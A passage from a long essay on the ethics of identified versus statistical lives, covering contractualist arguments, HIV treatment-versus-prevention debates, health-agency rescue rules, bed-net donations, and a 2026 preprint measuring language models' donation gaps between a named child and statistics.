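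For this to work, a small risk of death has to be serious enough to count against certain death, but not so serious that it excludes lesser harms, as the case of Bill and the broken fingers showed. Francis therefore measures a claim in two ways. The harm multiplied by its probability determines how much the claim adds to the total and whether it can exclude weaker claims on the other side. Whether the claim can itself be excluded depends on the full harm the person might suffer. In Miners, every worker could die, so every claim counts. Each has 2% of the weight of Jones's claim, so 100 of them add up to twice his. On this view, we should make the mine safer.

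The view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a lottery will pick one Californian at random to die, and we can either save that person or prevent a migraine for everyone in Texas. On this view, each Californian's risk is too small to exclude the migraines from consideration, so if there are enough migraines, we should prevent them and let the Californian die. But if we knew in advance who would die, we would have to save that person. Joe Horton has argued that it is bizarre to put saving a known victim ahead of preventing any number of trivial harms, but not to do the same for an unknown victim.

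Francis replies that we already make this distinction. Assuming that pollution is proportional to economic activity, he estimates that air pollution from manufacturing in-flight entertainment systems might kill 100 to 330 people a year. It isn't obvious that we should stop making the systems. But stopping would seem much more reasonable if production leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year. So even a theory that gives Jones no priority over two statistical lives can treat concentrated and spread risks differently when the competing harm is trivial.

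### How far the argument reaches

The table compares the verdicts when the alternative to rescuing one trapped miner changes. It assumes that numbers break ties between equally strong claims.

| Alternative to the rescue | Expected lives saved | Additive view | Ex post contractualism | Frick's argument | Francis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue two other trapped miners | 2 | alternative | alternative | alternative | alternative |
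| Cut 100 independent risks by two points each | 2 | alternative | depends on the rule | rescue | alternative |
| Cut the risk of a collapse that kills all 100 by two points | 2 | alternative | usually rescue | rescue | alternative |
| Cut 1,000 independent risks by two points each | 20 | alternative | alternative | rescue, unless other principles override it | alternative |

The argument would justify a model that saves two trapped miners over one, but saves the one over a safety programme with the same expected benefit as saving two. In the original mine item, each worker's risk falls by only 0.2 points, so each worker's claim is a tenth as strong as in Miners. The case for saving the trapped man is therefore at least as strong as it is in Miners.

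When expected deaths are equal, as with the watchman and the gas leak, the additive view ranks the two options equally, so choosing the person in greater danger doesn't conflict with it. With two expected deaths on the other side, someone who adds up all claims must disagree with Frick. At 20 expected deaths, even Frick doubts that the argument is enough. At 800, a defender of the rescue has to accept a conclusion that Francis considers plainly false, although Francis allows that a more complicated theory could give identified victims some limited priority.

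How thinly the risk is spread also matters. Suppose the two expected deaths fell on four workers who each had a 50% chance of dying. Steuwer thinks a 50% chance of death is close enough to certain death for the workers' claims to be added together, in which case they would outweigh Jones's. The argument for saving Jones depends on a large gap between his claim and each worker's. Nobody in this debate has said how large that gap must be, or exactly how many expected deaths it would take to override his claim.

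## Two other arguments for priority

Frick's case for Jones won't persuade anyone who rejects discounted complaints or the ban on adding complaints together. Two other defences of priority each avoid one of these assumptions. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues from within ex post contractualism, without discounting complaints. Stefánsson adds up people's chances of survival, but gives more weight to a gain for someone whose chance is low.

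### Gun and Box

Zameska argues against a principle that Steuwer formulated and thinks ex post contractualists would want to accept. Under this principle, *equal treatment for equal statistical loss*, we should treat two cases alike if they have "the same expectation of statistical loss" and differ only in "the distribution of possible losses across possible outcomes".

The principle came out of Steuwer's disagreement with the philosopher Victor Tadros. Suppose one option will certainly kill exactly one person, while another has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one person and a 25% chance of killing two. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Tadros prefers the second option, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid situations in which someone is bound to be harmed. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not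 someone else dies too, so the chance of a second death should cancel out the chance of none.

Zameska tests the principle with two acts, one of which you must perform. In Gun, you point a six-chamber revolver at a person and pull the trigger once. One chamber holds a bullet, and you don't know which. In Box, you press a button that destroys an opaque box, and there is a one in six chance that someone is inside. The expected loss is a sixth of a life in each case, so the principle implies that you should treat the two acts alike, perhaps by tossing a coin. Zameska thinks you must destroy the box.

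The reason lies in why contractualists want to justify their acts. They value a relationship of mutual recognition with other people. We often don't know whom an act will affect, so we think about *standpoints*, general positions such as "the person in the box", and ask what someone in that position could object to. For Zameska, a standpoint is only a way to represent real people, and an empty one gives us no objections to answer. A standpoint is *definite* if we know that at least one actual person occupies it, and *indefinite* if we don't know whether anyone does. The person facing the revolver occupies a definite standpoint even though she may not die, while the standpoint of the person in the box is indefinite because we don't know whether anyone is in there.

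| | Someone is in the box | The box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the box | justifiable, since both people have equally strong complaints | justifiable, since nobody is harmed |
| Fire the gun | justifiable, for the same reason | unjustifiable, since a real person bears a risk for nobody's sake |

Destroying the box is justifiable whatever it contains, while firing the gun is justifiable only if someone is inside. Zameska concludes that you should choose the act you are certain you can justify, even though the expected number of deaths is the same for both acts.

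The distinction between definite and indefinite standpoints does not reduce to the ones Frick and Steuwer use. Whether the bullet is in line with the barrel and whether the box is empty are both already settled, so the two cases don't differ in how objective the risk is. If a truly random device fired the gun, the victim would be luckless rather than doomed, but she would still be a real person. Zameska also describes a choice between imposing a large risk on one person who may not exist and a small risk on each of many people who do. Someone whose only aim was to avoid concentrated risk might choose the small risks, but Zameska's argument favours imposing the large one.

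Some contractualists hold a more idealised view, on which the reasons attached to a standpoint count whether or not anyone occupies it. Zameska answers that contractualists admit only personal objections, and an objection that belongs to nobody isn't personal. Others may say that Scanlon's theory assesses general rules, not single acts. In the long run, a rule of tossing a coin and a rule of always destroying the box would kill the same number of people. Zameska replies that only the rule of destroying the box requires no act that we can't justify to the person facing the gun. Under the coin rule, you would fire for the sake of an empty box in five cases out of twelve (a half times five-sixths). Zameska puts the figure at about one in six, but the argument depends only on this happening sometimes.

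A harder objection arises if there is a one in six chance that the box holds 100 people. The argument still seems to support destroying the box to spare one person a one in six risk. Zameska accepts that this is implausible but attributes it to contractualists' refusal to add complaints together, and allows that some readers will take the result as a reason to reject contractualism.

That answer doesn't help when there is at most one person on each side. The table doesn't depend on the odds being one in six. Suppose there is a 99% chance that someone is in the box, and the gun has a million chambers and one bullet. If the box is occupied, each person has the same undiscounted complaint, and if it is empty, firing the gun is unjustifiable. By the same reasoning, we should destroy a box that almost certainly contains a person to spare someone else a one in a million risk.

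Zameska suggests discounting a complaint by the chance that its standpoint is occupied. This would make things slightly worse here, since it would weaken the complaint of the person in the box and leave the other at full strength. We could avoid this result by discounting every complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, as Otsuka proposes. But then both complaints in the original Gun and Box are discounted to a sixth of their strength, and the difference between a real person and a possible one can at most break the tie.

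### Do the workers occupy definite standpoints?

Zameska extends the argument to identified victims. When we know who is in danger, we know that we owe somebody a justification. With statistical lives, we may be unsure whether there is or will be anyone to whom we owe one. Priority for identified people is therefore justified when identification tells us that a person exists, but not when it only makes her more vivid. Zameska adds that philosophers often hide this difference by stipulating that the statistical deaths will certainly occur.

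Each of the 100 workers in Miners is a real person who may or may not die, like the person facing the revolver. If that person occupies a definite standpoint, so does each worker, and the argument gives Jones no priority.

We could define the workers' standpoint differently, as that of "the worker whom only the safety measures would save". If the risks are independent, the chance that there will be such a worker is

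1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

and so this standpoint is indefinite. But then we could also define a standpoint in Gun as that of "the person whom the bullet will kill", which has a one in six chance of being occupied. Gun and Box would be alike again, and Zameska's argument against equal treatment would fail.

Even with the different definition, someone who wanted the smallest chance of acting unjustifiably would now make the mine safer instead of rescuing Jones. The safety measures have about a 13% chance of saving nobody, in which case we couldn't justify letting Jones die for them. But they have about a 60% chance of saving two or more workers. If numbers break ties, as Scanlon allows, we then couldn't justify Jones's rescue to those workers.

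The argument does apply when the beneficiaries may never exist. Suppose the future workers haven't been born, and the owners may close the mine before anyone works under the new roof supports. Jones certainly exists, but there may never be any workers for the supports to protect. This priority is much narrower than the one Frick defends. It gives Jones no advantage over the two doomed workers whose names are in the sealed envelope, because we know that they exist.

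### When a small chance is worth more

Stefánsson starts from the familiar idea that a pair of shoes is worth more to someone with none than to someone with three pairs. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's similar *priority view* of well-being, benefiting a person matters more the worse off she is. Stefánsson applies this to chances of survival. If Ann has a 50% chance of surviving the year and Bob has a 60% chance, then raising Ann's chance by ten percentage points does more good than raising Bob's by the same amount.

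Let v(p) be the moral value of a person's having a survival chance p. The value rises with p, but each further point usually adds less than the one before, so the curve is concave. If an option raises one person's chance from p₁ to q₁, another's from p₂ to q₂ and so on, its value is

[v(q₁) − v(p₁)] + [v(q₂) − v(p₂)] + …

and we should choose the option with the largest total, other things being equal. Stefánsson doesn't commit himself to a particular curve, but uses the square root as an illustration. In his version of the mine, each of 100 workers has an 80% chance of survival, and safety measures would raise it to 81%. Their gains add up to 0.56. Rescuing the trapped miner raises his chance from zero to one, which is a gain of 1, so he comes first although one expected death is at stake on each side.

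In Miners, the safety measures raise each worker's chance of survival from 97% to 99%. The table compares four illustrative curves. Rescuing Jones is worth 1 on each of them.

| Value of a survival chance p | 100 workers, 97% to 99% | 1,000 workers, 97% to 99% | One million people, zero to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (no diminishing value) | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| square root of p | 1.01 | 10.1 | 1,000 |
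| p to the power of 0.4 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 3,981 |
| 2p − p² | 0.08 | 0.8 | 2 |

The workers narrowly come first with the square root, but Jones comes first with the power of 0.4. Diminishing value doesn't decide Miners by itself, because the verdict depends on how quickly the value diminishes.

Under both power curves, the workers come first when there are 1,000 of them and 20 expected deaths. Stefánsson regards this as an advantage over Frick, who needs a second principle at that point. He also thinks his view improves on Norman Daniels's, which lets concentrated risk break ties but not outweigh even a slightly larger number of expected deaths. On Stefánsson's view, one principle explains why Jones may outweigh somewhat more than one expected death but not an unlimited number. How many he can outweigh depends on the curve. With 2p − p², he would come before 1,000 workers, and it would take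 more than 1,250 of them, or 25 expected deaths, to outweigh him.

The result also depends on the workers' initial chance of survival. If it were only 50% and the measures raised it to 52%, their gains would add up to 1.40 with the square root and 1.20 with the power of 0.4, so both curves would favour them. Stefánsson welcomes this, because he thinks people in special danger should have less priority when everyone else is also in great danger. He also argues that the view respects the equal worth of lives, because raising a survival chance from 10% to 20% has the same value whoever the person is.

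He uses "chance" to mean objective chance, in a sense that allows a coin toss to have a 50% chance of landing heads even if the laws of physics determine the result. On this Humean account, objective chances come from the system of rules that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit to the facts. "Identified" therefore means identifiable in principle, and a doomed child has a low chance of survival even if the doctors have lost the list.

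This gives Stefánsson an answer to the worry that we would pay to remain ignorant. Like Frick, he prefers a vaccine that will kill one child at random to one that will kill a known child, and he would pay more for it. If an oracle then offered to name the random vaccine's victim, someone who cared about chances on the evidence would have a reason to refuse. Stefánsson would have no such reason, because learning the name doesn't change the objective chances. But he must also say that the random vaccine is worth the extra cost even if the oracle has already named the child, and he admits that many people will find this counterintuitive.

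### Is a chance of survival a good?

Żuradzki criticises the wider family of arguments that we should distribute chances and risks fairly. Daniels thinks we have an extra reason to save Alice rather than one of her four friends, because her risk is concentrated. The reason would be stronger if the friends' danger were spread over 100 people. John Broome and Ben Saunders similarly treat a chance as something we can share fairly when we cannot share the benefit.

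Żuradzki repeats Hare's objection that the good in question is living, not having had a chance of living, so someone who dies is not significantly better off for having had excellent prospects. Stefánsson would like to say that a chance can be good for a person even if the hoped-for outcome never happens, though he thinks his argument could work without this claim.

The objection also applies to his treatment of lotteries. When two patients need the only kidney, a coin toss gives each a 50% chance. Using the square root, the two chances are worth about 1.41 in total, while giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 1. Yet either way, one patient lives and the other dies, and it is equally good whichever patient lives. The lottery is therefore better than choosing a patient, although no result of the lottery is better than the result of choosing. This violates *statewise dominance*,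 a standard principle of decision theory. Stefánsson replies that we may, for some purposes, count the chance each patient had as part of the outcome. That reply will persuade only someone who already thinks an unfulfilled chance matters.

Żuradzki also argues that distributing chances fairly can favour unidentified people. In his example, Anthony and four other men will all die if we do nothing. We can save Anthony, or we can save one of the other four without knowing which, so each of them has a 25% chance. Someone who wants to spread chances fairly should give the four their chances. If we value each chance at its square root, the four chances are worth 4 × 0.5 = 2 in total, while Anthony's certain rescue is worth 1. Hare would save Anthony if there is no fact in advance about which of the four we would save, because he thinks it better to do something fairly bad to each of four people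 than something very bad to one.

Stefánsson's answer to a similar case applies here. In his sense, how identified people are depends only on their risk, and all five men will die without help, so none of them is more identified than the others. Żuradzki's example therefore doesn't refute the principle, but it does limit what the principle can justify. It can justify giving priority to people because their chances are low, but not because we know in advance whom we would save.

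A related problem is more serious for the two power curves. With the square root, giving a million doomed people a one in a million chance each is worth 1,000 times as much as saving one person for certain, although both save one life in expectation. Stefánsson replies that it would be a mistake to ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people. But on the same curve, giving that chance to only 1,001 people outweighs the certain rescue, even though the chance of saving anybody is then about 0.1%. With a power of 0.4, which puts Jones first in Miners, 252 people are enough.

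Curves that are flatter near zero avoid this. With 2p − p², a million tiny chances are worth only 2, but Jones then outweighs 20 expected deaths. Someone could draw a curve that avoids both results, but she would be choosing it to match her verdicts, so she couldn't use it to support them.

### Moving danger around

If chances matter in themselves, we may have a reason to move danger from one person to another without reducing it. Nir Eyal imagines a power station operator during the Blitz who sees a lit streetlamp outside a house. German pilots are using lights as targets, so switching the lamp off would probably save the residents. But the city is so densely built that the bombs would then hit another house. Stefánsson thinks the operator has a reason to switch it off even at some financial cost, provided chance decides which house is hit instead. He accepts that some readers will find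 this hard to believe, although part of their reluctance may come from thinking that the operator would be helping to harm the new victims.

Chances also change over time. Suppose the miners had drawn lots for the shift on which the roof collapsed, so that Jones had been no more likely than anyone else to be trapped. Stefánsson thinks Jones still comes first, because the collapse has made his chances worse than the others'. But a patient who loses the toss for the kidney also has worse chances afterwards, and we don't toss again. Stefánsson answers that we met the two patients' claims by tossing, whereas the collapse gave Jones a new claim that nobody has met yet.

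His reply to another objection affects Miners more directly. Four people are in one lifeboat and one person is in another, and we can reach only one boat. If we value each person's survival chance at its square root, the best option is a lottery that gives the four a 94% chance and the lone passenger a 6% chance. Many people think we should save the four without a lottery. To reduce the risk of saving the smaller number, Stefánsson suggests that each extra point of survival chance might start to gain value again as survival gets close to certain. Going from 99% to 100% might then matter more than going from 59% to 60%.

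In his own mine case, he assumes that the workers' chances of survival are too low for this to happen, and his illustration gives each of them a 20% risk of death. The workers in Miners already have a 97% chance of survival. If every percentage point above 97% counted twice as much as it does on the two power curves, their gains would be about 2.02 or 1.62, while Jones's gain would rise by less than 0.02, so the workers would come first on both curves. The roof supports in the original mine item raise each worker's chance from 99.8% to 100%, where the extra value would be most likely to apply.

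## Treating the sick or preventing new cases

Health ministries and aid agencies face a choice like the one in Miners whenever they divide a budget between people who are already ill and people who may become ill. With HIV/AIDS, the choice led to a long public dispute. Antiretroviral drugs control the virus but do not cure the infection, so a patient needs them for life, and at first they were very expensive. Physicians for Human Rights recounts that early in the pandemic, many policymakers at the World Health Organization and the United Nations thought it much more cost-effective to concentrate on prevention and, where possible, offer the dying palliative care. Others made worse arguments against treatment. In 2001 Andrew Natsios, the most senior US foreign aid official, said that the drug regimens were too complex for Africans who had never seen a clock or a watch.

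Donors paid for treatment anyway. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, the share of people needing treatment who received it rose from less than 5% in 2003 to about 43% in 2009, when about four million patients in poor countries were on subsidised drugs.

### Brock and Wikler's case for prevention

In 2009 Brock and Wikler argued that donors with a limited long-term budget should not favour patients if prevention would save more lives. Their main reason was that identified and statistical lives have equal worth, a principle they extended to lives saved now and later. *Treatment, Prevention, and Bad Bioethics* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, summarises two other reasons for putting patients first that Brock and Wikler criticised.

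One argument for treating the sick first is that they need help urgently. Brock and Wikler answer that urgency matters only when a shortage is temporary. A doctor on a busy night saves the most people by seeing the most urgent cases first, because the others can safely wait. If the shortage is permanent, the people who wait will die too, and treating the urgent cases first no longer saves more lives.

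The other reason is that patients are worse off than healthy people who are at risk. Brock and Wikler reply that without prevention, some of those healthy people will catch the virus, develop AIDS and be just as badly off as today's patients, only later.

The number of lives that prevention saves also depends on how long the shortage lasts. Suppose that the same money could either save 100 patients or prevent 200 infections, and that everyone with the virus dies without treatment and survives with it. If 43% of the 200 would have received drugs later, prevention saves only the other 114 from death. But if the number of places in treatment is fixed, the 86 who would have been treated leave their places to patients who would otherwise have died, so prevention saves 200 lives. If donors expand treatment until everyone who needs it receives it, preventing an infection saves the cost of a lifetime's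 drugs but not a life. Brock and Wikler's case is therefore strongest if the shortage is permanent.

Trials later showed that antiretroviral drugs can also prevent infection, so a clinic could give the same pills to a sick person or a healthy one. In *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical to Divert Antiretroviral Drugs from Treatment to Prevention*, Macklin and Cowan (2012) concluded that it would be wrong to watch patients with treatable AIDS worsen and die so that others could use the drugs for prevention. They argued that urgency, priority for the worse off and the *rule of rescue* together outweigh the duty to prevent as many deaths as possible. The rule of rescue is the bioethicist Albert Jonsen's term for the felt duty to save identifiable people from imminent death whatever the cost.

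*Treatment, Prevention, and Bad Bioethics* argues that Macklin and Cowan repeat the principles Brock and Wikler had criticised without answering the criticisms. It suggests a more interesting defence: there may be no fact yet about which individuals will catch the virus, so no particular person can object to a lack of prevention. The post says this defence would probably fail too. At most it would cover infections that are still undetermined, not those of people who are already bound to be victims, like the two workers in the sealed envelope.

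Frick offers a different defence in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, where he disputes Brock and Wikler's claim that the equal worth of lives rules out any priority for identified ones. Rüger notes that the chapter relies on the same premise as Miners, that certain harm gives a stronger claim than possible harm. Suppose a patient will die without the drugs, while a prevention campaign would lower each healthy adult's risk of a fatal infection from 2% to 1%. The patient's claim is then 100 times as strong as any one healthy adult's, however many healthy adults there are.

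Frick can therefore agree that people infected next year will be just as badly off as today's patients, but he denies that any of them has an equally strong claim now. An ex post contractualist would side with Brock and Wikler on this point.

Early treatment can also prevent new cases, because patients who take the drugs are less likely to pass on the virus. Frick discusses this strategy, called *treatment-as-prevention*, in a postscript. He thinks it scientifically promising but denies that it removes the moral conflict. If there are too few pills, a clinic might still have to choose between a patient close to death and a recently infected man who feels well but has several partners. Treating the man might prevent more deaths in the long run, but the other patient would die.

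### What sets patients apart

Patients and future cases differ in more than whether we can identify them. Patients are in need now, they would benefit sooner, each is more certain to benefit, and some already have a relationship with a clinic.

If what matters is how well a person's whole life goes, present need is a weak reason for priority. Someone who catches HIV at 20 and dies at 30 has a worse life, other things being equal, than someone who first falls ill at 60. On this view, a donor who wants to help the worst off should sometimes choose prevention over treatment.

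Timing matters mainly because it affects probabilities. During the ten years before a new infection becomes fatal, drugs may become cheaper or a cure may arrive, so preventing an infection is less certain to save a life than treating a dying patient. But once we reduce the expected number of lives saved to allow for this, it is hard to see why the date of a death should count again.

A relationship with a clinic can create a real obligation. If a clinic has started a patient on drugs and she has relied on it, she can object to being abandoned. Most people who needed treatment in 2009 could not make this objection, because no clinic had taken them on. A healthy person could make it if a clinic had promised her preventive pills and then withdrawn them.

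That leaves certainty of benefit, which can mean certainty that somebody will be saved or a large increase in a particular person's chance of survival. Suppose a campaign would lower one million people's independent risks of a fatal infection by 0.1 percentage points each. It would save 1,000 lives in expectation and would almost certainly save hundreds, so the officials in charge could be at least as sure of saving somebody as a doctor treating one patient. But each person's chance of survival would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, while the patient's may rise by almost 100. Frick's argument rests on this difference between concentrated and spread risk.

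This difference can also favour prevention. A baby whose mother has untreated HIV is at much greater risk of infection than most adults, so the baby has a strong claim to preventive drugs despite not being ill. A dying patient has a weak claim to treatment that would raise their chance of survival by only one percentage point.

The same conflict arises within prevention. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses a problem named after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, in which saving the greater number conflicts with saving those most at risk. For example, a health ministry might have to choose between lowering the risk of death by ten percentage points for each of 1,000 people in great danger and lowering it by 0.01 points for each of two million people in slight danger. The first programme would save 100 lives in expectation and the second 200. The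 additive view favours the second, while ex ante contractualism favours the first because each person in great danger gains 1,000 times as much as each person in slight danger. John argues that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not all.

### Rules chosen before anyone is trapped

In Miners, we compare the claims after Jones is trapped. Suppose instead that the company chooses a rule beforehand, when everyone knows that one of its 101 miners will be trapped but nobody knows which one. Under a rule of rescue, the company will spend the money on digging that miner out. Under a rule of prevention, it will make the mine safer and leave the trapped miner to die. As in Miners, each of the other 100 then has a 3% risk of a fatal accident without the safety measures and a 1% risk with them. Each miner's overall risk of death is

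- 1/101 × 0% + 100/101 × 3% ≈ 3.0% under the rule of rescue
- 1/101 × 100% + 100/101 × 1% ≈ 2.0% under the rule of prevention

The rule of prevention gives every miner better prospects, so the ex ante Pareto principle, which Frick uses to defend risky vaccines, seems to require it. Ex ante reasoning appears to support saving Jones if it is applied after the collapse, but saving the statistical lives if it is applied before.

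Each percentage is the expected number of deaths under that rule, three or two, divided by 101. If everyone has an equal chance of being trapped, the rule with fewer expected deaths is always better for everyone in advance. An additive theorist can therefore argue that contractualists should choose the same rules as she does, even if they disagree with her about what to do once Jones is trapped.

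However, the miners may not be equally likely to be trapped. Suppose the collapse will trap one of the ten miners who work at a particular coal face. A face worker's risk of death is 2.7% under the rule of rescue and 10.9% under the rule of prevention. For the other 91 miners, the risk is still 3% under rescue and 1% under prevention. Choosing prevention over rescue now raises each face worker's risk by 8.2 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by two, so an ex ante contractualist would choose the rule of rescue even before the collapse. The expected number of deaths is the same as before, and only our knowledge of who is likely to be trapped has changed.

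This limits how far the argument applies to HIV. Patients who already have the virus don't have the same prospects as everyone else, and a rule that denies them drugs is not in their interest. To say that they would have agreed to it, we have to imagine them choosing before they knew they were infected. The argument fits better when a new health service sets rules for diseases that anyone might get.

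Even when the miners' chances are equal, Frick can reject the rule of prevention with the Decomposition Test, which requires us to justify each act at the time we perform it. The company can justify announcing the rule to all 101 miners. But when the company has to leave Jones in the shaft, he faces certain death, while each of the others stands to gain only two percentage points in their chance of survival. The company can't answer his complaint by saying that the rule once gave him better prospects.

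This answer is less convincing here than for the medical experiments on citizens chosen by lot, where doctors seriously harm someone against her will for the benefit of others. The mining company fails to save someone because it has committed its money to protecting others. Many people would allow the company, but not the doctors, to follow a rule that everyone had good reason to accept in advance. The Decomposition Test does not distinguish the two cases, because its result depends only on how strong people's complaints are when the act takes place.

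The test also puts the miners at greater risk. If they know the company will always abandon its rule when someone is trapped, each has a 3% risk of death instead of 2%, so they would all prefer a company that could keep its word. Someone who insures her house and never has a fire may wish she had kept the premiums, but she can't complain that the insurer treated her unfairly. A defender of the rule could say the same to Jones, who benefited from better prospects but was unlucky. Frick could reply that losing some premiums is very different from being left to die, and that Jones's earlier prospects are no use to him now.

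It also matters whether Jones actually agreed to the rule. If the miners voted for it and Jones voted with them, the company can appeal to his decision as well as his interests. Frick could allow for this without giving up the test, since a person's consent can affect whether an act is justifiable to him when it happens. But it would be harder to hold Jones to an agreement he never made, even if he would have made it if asked.

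The verdict can also depend on when the company spends the money. Suppose it pays for the safety measures a month before the collapse. The measures are then in every miner's interest, so the purchase passes the test. When Jones is trapped, no money is left for a rescue and the company has nothing to refuse him. If it had still had the money when the mine collapsed, the test would have required it to save him. A company that wants to follow the rule of prevention can therefore do so by paying early. Frick could accept this, because we can't owe Jones a rescue we are unable to provide. But then planners can avoid strong complaints by making sure in advance that they will be unable to respond to them.

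### The rule of rescue in health agencies

Agencies that decide which treatments a public health service will pay for are in a similar position to the mining company before the collapse. They set rules that will apply for years, often to patients who have not yet fallen ill. But people also expect them to respond when a particular patient is dying. *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue* (2008) notes that this can cause considerable ethical and political difficulty when the treatment is a costly new cancer drug.

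The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on health and social care in England, rejects the rule of rescue, which its *Our principles* describes as a wish to save a known person from death "no matter how much it costs". NICE says it cannot apply the rule because its main concern is the needs of the whole population. Money spent on one treatment is unavailable for other uses, including help for future patients "who are not known and not represented". Where it can, NICE compares treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of life weighted by the patient's health. *Our principles* describes treatments that cost less than £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year as generally cost-effective.

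Frick allows that rescuing Jones would be wrong if enough other lives were at stake, so he isn't defending an absolute duty to rescue, which would be easy to reject. His argument would support a more limited exception, under which an agency would pay somewhat more to save one person from almost certain death than to prevent the same number of expected deaths spread among many people.

NICE does make other kinds of exceptions. Its committees may recommend a less cost-effective treatment in circumstances set out in its methods, and it applies a different threshold to some treatments for very rare diseases. NICE defends a separate programme for these diseases on the grounds that the patients are few and widely scattered, there is little evidence about how to treat them, and guidance may overlook them. It hopes to encourage research and give these patients fairer access to treatment. None of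 these reasons depends on a patient being identified or close to death.

Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC), which advises the government on which medicines to subsidise, allows a rule of rescue in exceptional cases. PBAC's *Basis for any claim for the 'rule of rescue'* (2016) sets four conditions:

- No other treatment exists in Australia for these patients, whether a drug or something else.
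- The disease is severe, gets progressively worse and is likely to cause an early death.
- Very few patients have it.
- The medicine helps them enough to count as a rescue.

The committee considers the rule only when it would otherwise reject a medicine, usually because the medicine costs too much for its benefit. Even when all four conditions hold, the committee may reject the medicine. It keeps the conditions narrow because the rule would make less difference to each medicine if it applied to many.

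None of the conditions requires the committee to know who the patients are, so someone who develops the disease next year qualifies as easily as someone who has it now. The second condition comes closest to Frick's argument because it favours people at high risk of death, and PBAC gives the rule more influence the closer they are to dying. But PBAC also gives the rule more influence the younger the age at which they might die, which is a separate reason for priority.

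The condition that the group be small does not fit Frick's argument, because a dying patient's claim is just as strong when 10,000 people share her disease as when ten do. Keeping the group small limits what the exception costs, but that affects the agency's budget, not what it owes each patient.

The first condition also has the odd result that a second medicine for the same disease can't qualify once the committee has accepted one under the rule, because patients then have an alternative. This is true even if the second manufacturer asks only to be listed at a comparable cost.

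The argument from rules chosen in advance may support some exceptions for rare diseases. A person born with a fatal genetic disease never had the same prospects as the rest of the population, just as the ten face workers never had the same prospects as the other miners. A funding rule that is best for a person with average risks may be very bad for her. If we measure her complaint from birth, rather than from an imaginary time when she might have been anyone, she can object to the rule before she has any symptoms.

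### Should contractualists buy bed nets?

Effective altruists, who look for the ways of giving that do the most good, have debated what ex ante contractualism implies for donors. Their usual example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides insecticide-treated bed nets. Some argue that a contractualist should fund it before work to prevent human extinction. Preventing extinction would save a vast number of people, but a donation to that work lowers each person's risk by a minute amount, while a net lowers the risk to the child who sleeps under it by more.

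But the same reasoning seems to count against nets when the alternative is saving an identified person. Suppose that Mary has a rare disease that will certainly kill her unless donors spend $1 billion on a cure. If a net costs $3 and lowers the recipient's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, the same money would buy about 333 million nets and save about one million lives in expectation. Mary's claim is still more than 300 times as strong as any recipient's, so an ex ante contractualist who never adds claims together must save Mary. The average net probably lowers the risk by less than 0.3 points, but even a tenth of that benefit would save about 100,000 people in expectation.

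Some defenders answer that contractualists need only compare the options that donors are seriously considering. If these are bed nets and research on extinction, the nets are the better choice, and Mary isn't part of the comparison. This may be enough for a donor who has only those two options. But it means that a donor loses her reason for buying nets as soon as she hears about Mary.

Another reply is that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small ones. Mary is asking for $1 billion, while each child needs only $3. If we divide each person's benefit by its cost, a child's claim to a net is a million times as strong as Mary's claim to the cure:

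(0.003 / 3) ÷ (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 1,000,000

But this calculation also removes Jones's priority. In Miners, the rescue costs as much as protecting all 100 workers, so protecting one worker costs a hundredth as much. If the rescue costs one unit, Jones's claim is 1 / 1 = 1, and each worker's is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. This favours the workers by two to one, the same ratio as the expected lives saved. Dividing by cost gives the additive verdict because a rescue that costs 100 times as much uses money that could have helped 100 people. A contractualist who wants to keep some priority for Jones needs a weaker adjustment for cost, and a reason not to adjust fully.

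A more modest defence treats ex ante contractualism as only one of the views that should guide a donor. The theory captures the idea that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable, and identifying people matters because that is how we learn who they are. A donor who takes this idea seriously but also cares about the number of lives saved would not have to spend $1 billion on Mary, and might divide her money between nets and other causes.

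Ex ante contractualism can even discourage donors from looking for better ways to help. Suppose a charity is about to save Amina, but could first do research that might lead it to save Ben or Chloe instead, with an equal chance for each of the three. Amina would lose 67 percentage points, while Ben and Chloe would gain 33 each. Amina has the strongest complaint, so on this view the charity should not do the research. But it could first compare only Amina and Ben, giving each a 50% chance, since her loss would equal his gain. It could then add Chloe, who would gain 33 points while the other two lost only 17 each. The charity may therefore reach three equal chances in two steps but not in one.

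## What language models do with named victims

Donors and health agencies can now ask a language model about choices like these. The main evidence on how models respond to identified and statistical victims comes from *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), a single-author preprint posted in April. It reports 51,955 trials with 16 models in ten experiments.

The prompts tell the model that it has earned $5 for completing a survey and may donate any whole number of dollars. No money actually changes hands. The first experiment adapts Small and colleagues' appeal for Rokia and their paragraph of famine statistics. On average, the models gave $4.06 to an identified child and $3.79 in response to the statistics. Raiyan reports this gap as a Cohen's d of 0.223, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

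On the same scale, the models' average effect is about as large as the human one. Raiyan calls it about twice as large, taking 0.10 as the human figure for a single victim, but the 2016 meta-analysis reported that figure as a correlation, which corresponds to a d of about 0.20. The models' effect looks larger only if we accept Maier and colleagues' later estimate, which put the correlation in people at almost zero.

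### Differences between models

The average hides large differences, as this selection shows.

| Model (developer) | Identified child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct (Meta) | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
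| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
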